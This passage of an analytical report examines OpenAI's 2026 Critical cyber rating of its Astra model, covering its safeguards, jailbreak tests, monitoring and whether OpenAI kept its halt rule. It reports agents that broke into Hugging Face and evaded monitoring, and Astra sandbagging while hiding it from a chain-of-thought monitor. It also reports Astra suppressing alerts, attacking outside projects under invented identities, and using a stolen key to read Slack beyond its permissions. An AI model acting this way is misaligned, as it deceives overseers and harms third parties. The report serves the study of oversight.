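The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting another way, such as by the number of people misled, could produce a far larger sum. An order governing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than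 penalties of either size.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His point about other labs may be relevant to what counts as reasonable care, but it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling in the case.

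## Astra, the first model rated Critical

Less than three weeks after learning that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in another model, Astra, which it was still developing. It published the announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August 2026. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and assessments by experts. It released Astra 27 days later.

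| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Described a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
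| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Members of Congress were meanwhile stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI did not say which of the two Critical conditions Astra met, the one on zero-day exploits in many hardened systems or the one on new strategies for attacking hardened targets.

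OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The model is given a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so a perfect score is not evidence that it can find zero-days. It also earns full marks if any one of five attempts ends with the model running its own code.

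OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from memory and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built its own set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this set, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI notes that these results came from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so an ordinary user would not get the same help.

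Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, the test behind the July break-in. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, although OpenAI has since switched to a version of the test that keeps the model offline.

The expert-led work is much closer to the first condition. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, which work on parts of a task in parallel. The company's security experts monitored safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not let them offer ideas or steer the research.

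After 29 hours, Astra had combined several previously unknown browser flaws into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. It did so in another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours.

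Irregular, the security company that had also tested the earlier models, found a similar jump. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", or Astra may have needed the long runs and many subagents that OpenAI gave it.

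Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none of them in February. Astra completed nine out of ten at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. It was no better at hiding, scoring 52% on evasion compared with 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex, although Irregular may have changed the challenges between the two tests.

| Result | Zero-days in many hardened systems | New strategies against hardened targets |
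|---|---|---|
| 100% on ExploitBench | Weak evidence, because the flaws were known | None |
| OpenAI's 20 newer flaws | Some, from the two zero-days, but all in one piece of software | None |
| Browser and operating system | Strong, but only two systems | Some, since Astra planned the work itself, but it attacked single products in a laboratory |
| Irregular's tests | Strong on the range of products, weak on hardening | Some, from the multi-stage attacks |

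OpenAI's summary of its finding softens the framework's first condition. OpenAI says Astra can attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", whereas the framework's wording is "without human intervention". The browser test meets only the softer wording, because people noticed the missing protections and set the new target. "Many" is also a somewhat loose description of a browser, an operating system and the products Irregular tested.

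Even so, the rating is much better supported than February's High rating. In August, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber below Critical, even though that model had found hundreds of flaws in an operating system. Astra also built the working exploits, almost unaided. The rating is still a matter of judgement, because OpenAI published no indicative thresholds for Critical in cybersecurity, though the same system card gives them for biology.

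### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI planned its safeguards around three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. A malicious user might cause one of these with Astra's help, or Astra might do so by acting without permission.

Restricting access was the simplest protection. At launch, ordinary users could have Astra review code for security problems but not write exploits. Only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities. The restrictions considerably hindered honest defenders, who use exploits to prove that a flaw is real and decide what to repair first. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits. With Daybreak Blue settings, which OpenAI planned to extend to Astra later, it completed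 92%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this drawback. Fouad Matin, the OpenAI researcher, said that without suitable safeguards the same abilities "could also make attackers more effective".

OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI partly allowed for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training.

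With a refusal rate of 91.5%, about one prompt in twelve still gets through. If each prompt had the same independent chance of working, an attacker who tried eight would have about an even chance that at least one worked. But this test measured the model alone. In the product, separate classifiers also check the model's output, and OpenAI can switch suspicious accounts to a stricter version that refuses most dual-use requests.

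Four outside organisations tried to jailbreak the whole system and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it addressed them. Testers at the UK's AISI had needed six to ten hours to find universal jailbreaks for earlier models, but the system card gives no comparable AISI figure for Astra. That figure would have been better evidence of whether a skilled group could still jailbreak the system.

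### Monitoring the model itself

For its own use of Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated the computers it ran on and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. OpenAI now accepts that the framework requires safeguards for internal use of this model because of both its cyber skills and its ability to act autonomously. In February, the company had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

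Isolation mattered because Astra could sometimes break through software like that in OpenAI's own research systems. In a test of 22 challenges based on such software, all but one involving a zero-day, Astra broke through in 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on this software alone, because there are other barriers around it.

The new monitoring uses classifiers to check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A response within an hour would have been fast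 enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents took nearly 13 hours to gain control of several groups of servers, but it might be too slow for an agent that needs only minutes to copy a database.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores) and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, the requirement has also covered every other use of Astra with tools inside the company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that escaped in July had gone unmonitored because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated it.

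The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is too high if it means OpenAI's whole computing capacity, because the company also uses computing power for work that isn't monitored. The monitoring is still a large recurring expense, and better evidence of commitment than a promise would be.

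OpenAI built a similar monitor for customers' use of Astra. It reviews work as it happens and can pause a conversation, but OpenAI concedes that harm may occur before the pause. The monitor receives some API requests as separate fragments, which it cannot join or stop.

A more basic problem is that Astra's written reasoning (its chain of thought) is less informative than that of earlier models. It tends to be shorter and sometimes leaves out evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there. In reasoning passages of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about what to write 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with about four minutes for Sol.

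OpenAI then told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, although it had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried this of its own accord, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A model that can deliberately underperform without being noticed could also receive a lower risk rating than it should. OpenAI has no sign that Astra did this, and a model hiding its cyber skills would be unlikely to get a Critical rating. The problem could matter more in biology or AI self-improvement, where Astra scored below the next threshold.

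The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor also had access to Astra's actions, but it caught almost none of the deliberate mistakes. Monitors with this access did much better when the actions were plainly harmful. In one test, they caught all attacks on forbidden targets, even when OpenAI had told Astra to hide them. But in some sabotage tests, Astra kept OpenAI's production system from raising its most urgent alert. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it has not published the limit.

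### What the off-limits test can show

OpenAI says the main protection against a model acting on its own is the model's alignment, with monitoring as a second layer. It tested alignment in a scenario based on the July break-in. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, planted an extra copy of the secret answer in nearby systems that the model was not supposed to attack, and ran both models with their production safeguards off.

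At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits systems in about 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. When OpenAI repeated the test later in September with slight changes, Sol's rate was 59.6% and Astra's was again zero.

The difference is far too large to be chance. OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks but did not train Astra on traps built to resemble this one, so practice doesn't explain the result either. The test is therefore good evidence that Astra is less inclined than Sol to cheat in this way.

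It is weaker evidence that Astra would never do so. If Astra had gone through 500 runs without a failure, for example, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July. At a 0.6% failure rate, about 60 of every ten thousand agents would attack, and one of those could be enough to start a message board.

Astra may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In its reasoning on these tasks, it often considered whether they were deliberately impossible. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that, at the highest effort, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

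AISI's results are more worrying. Its testers gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the challenge. It wrote malicious code for them, invented identities to deceive their developers, and sometimes made useful contributions first to win their trust. When AISI made it clearer that the internet was off limits, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs.

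Everything in AISI's test was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility, sometimes after spotting actual mistakes in the simulation. AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's behavior. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the test was simulated, the result is much less alarming. But models from other companies have attacked real systems after deciding they were fake.

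In both tests, Astra had to work out that the target was forbidden. It never failed in OpenAI's test but failed about one time in eight in AISI's, so OpenAI's result does not carry over even to a fairly similar situation. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI said more about the limits of its alignment tests, including that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

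OpenAI also compared the models on ordinary work by replaying 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks with both Astra and Sol. The company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with Sol. Astra still sometimes assumed permissions that nobody had given it. In one of the flagged cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

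### Whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt

Once a model is rated Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The version in force in August 2026 still contained no such standard, although OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

The two-week training pause is the obvious candidate for the halt, although its dates do not fit well. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns, and notes that the framework had committed the company to a pause at Critical. On 18 August OpenAI described the pause in the past tense. If it was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI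 later wrote that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. The pause also covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release.

After 7 August, OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. A significant number of workloads and the largest planned training run were still on hold on 18 August. Some training and testing of Astra continued, as did smaller-scale training. The company said its measures were meant to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely", so it is hard to call them a halt. The framework does not call for slowing development, although Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would do so "as required by" the framework.

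It would be a weak defence for OpenAI to say that the rule did not yet apply because, until 1 September, it only suspected that Astra was Critical. In February it had applied the High safeguards on the same kind of suspicion, and the framework calls for "extreme caution" with models that OpenAI merely forecasts will reach Critical. The defence would also fail for the period after 1 September, when OpenAI had found Astra to be Critical and went on to release it.

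A better defence is that OpenAI had by then specified the missing safeguards in stricter requirements for Astra. It stopped the work that fell short of them and let the rest continue. A halt is meant to prevent dangerous work without adequate protection, and this approach does that fairly well. It also allowed OpenAI to continue safety research, which it moved to the new secure systems first. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours stopping individual workloads over stopping everything.

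The weakness in this defence is that OpenAI never published a Critical standard or identified its new requirements as one. The system card lists many measures but not how well they must work. OpenAI justified the release with the test it applies to High models, which is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a company can satisfy the rule by adopting private requirements while development continues, the rule adds little to that test.

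Some critics had predicted this difficulty. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Another commentary on the same version, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, took Critical to mean "do not train further" and, ideally, go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. On that reading, OpenAI clearly broke its rule, because it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra four days before announcing the finding.

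OpenAI's own 2023 rule would have given outsiders more to check, because it made both development and release depend on a model's score with its safeguards on. Astra might have passed, because its safeguards block most advanced cyber work, but OpenAI would have had to show this with a score.

OpenAI's broader case is that it slowed down and was open about it. The company says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It announced its suspicion about Astra within a day, though it could have waited until the release. According to Axios, Pachocki also told reporters that OpenAI had to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere. If attackers are about to get tools like Astra from another developer, defenders will need them too. That is a reason to release the model to defenders, but it does not explain why OpenAI left its own rule unfinished for 16 months.

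On the published evidence, OpenAI probably broke the rule as written, though it respected much of the rule's purpose. It had also expected to update the framework first, and it clearly did not. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and on 1 September it judged Astra by the 2025 definitions. SB 53 offers little remedy for either failure because the law no longer applies to the framework.

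A full halt in August would not necessarily have made the public safer. OpenAI could have met the requirement by publishing, before it resumed work, a short standard with figures for how reliably the safeguards must refuse, detect and contain. Outsiders could then have compared Astra's results with that standard. They now know that Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks in one test, but not whether a rate of 85% would have stopped the release.

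### GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and the missing framework

On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

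OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was presumably ready to sell, is the best evidence that its unpublished standards have some force. The decision also suggests that this version lost some of the improvement in alignment that the first Astra had made over GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals only in Daybreak Red, its most restricted tier, as it does with the first Astra. This restriction is consistent with a Critical rating but does not confirm one. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September, are rated High and have the safeguards OpenAI built for GPT-5.6.

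In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It had promised in August to extend the framework to cover training as well as release, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that a new version was in preparation. In a September policy statement, OpenAI also called for international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop". It does not appear to have published a revised rule of its own on this by early December 2026, so its only public rule for a Critical model is the one from April 2025.
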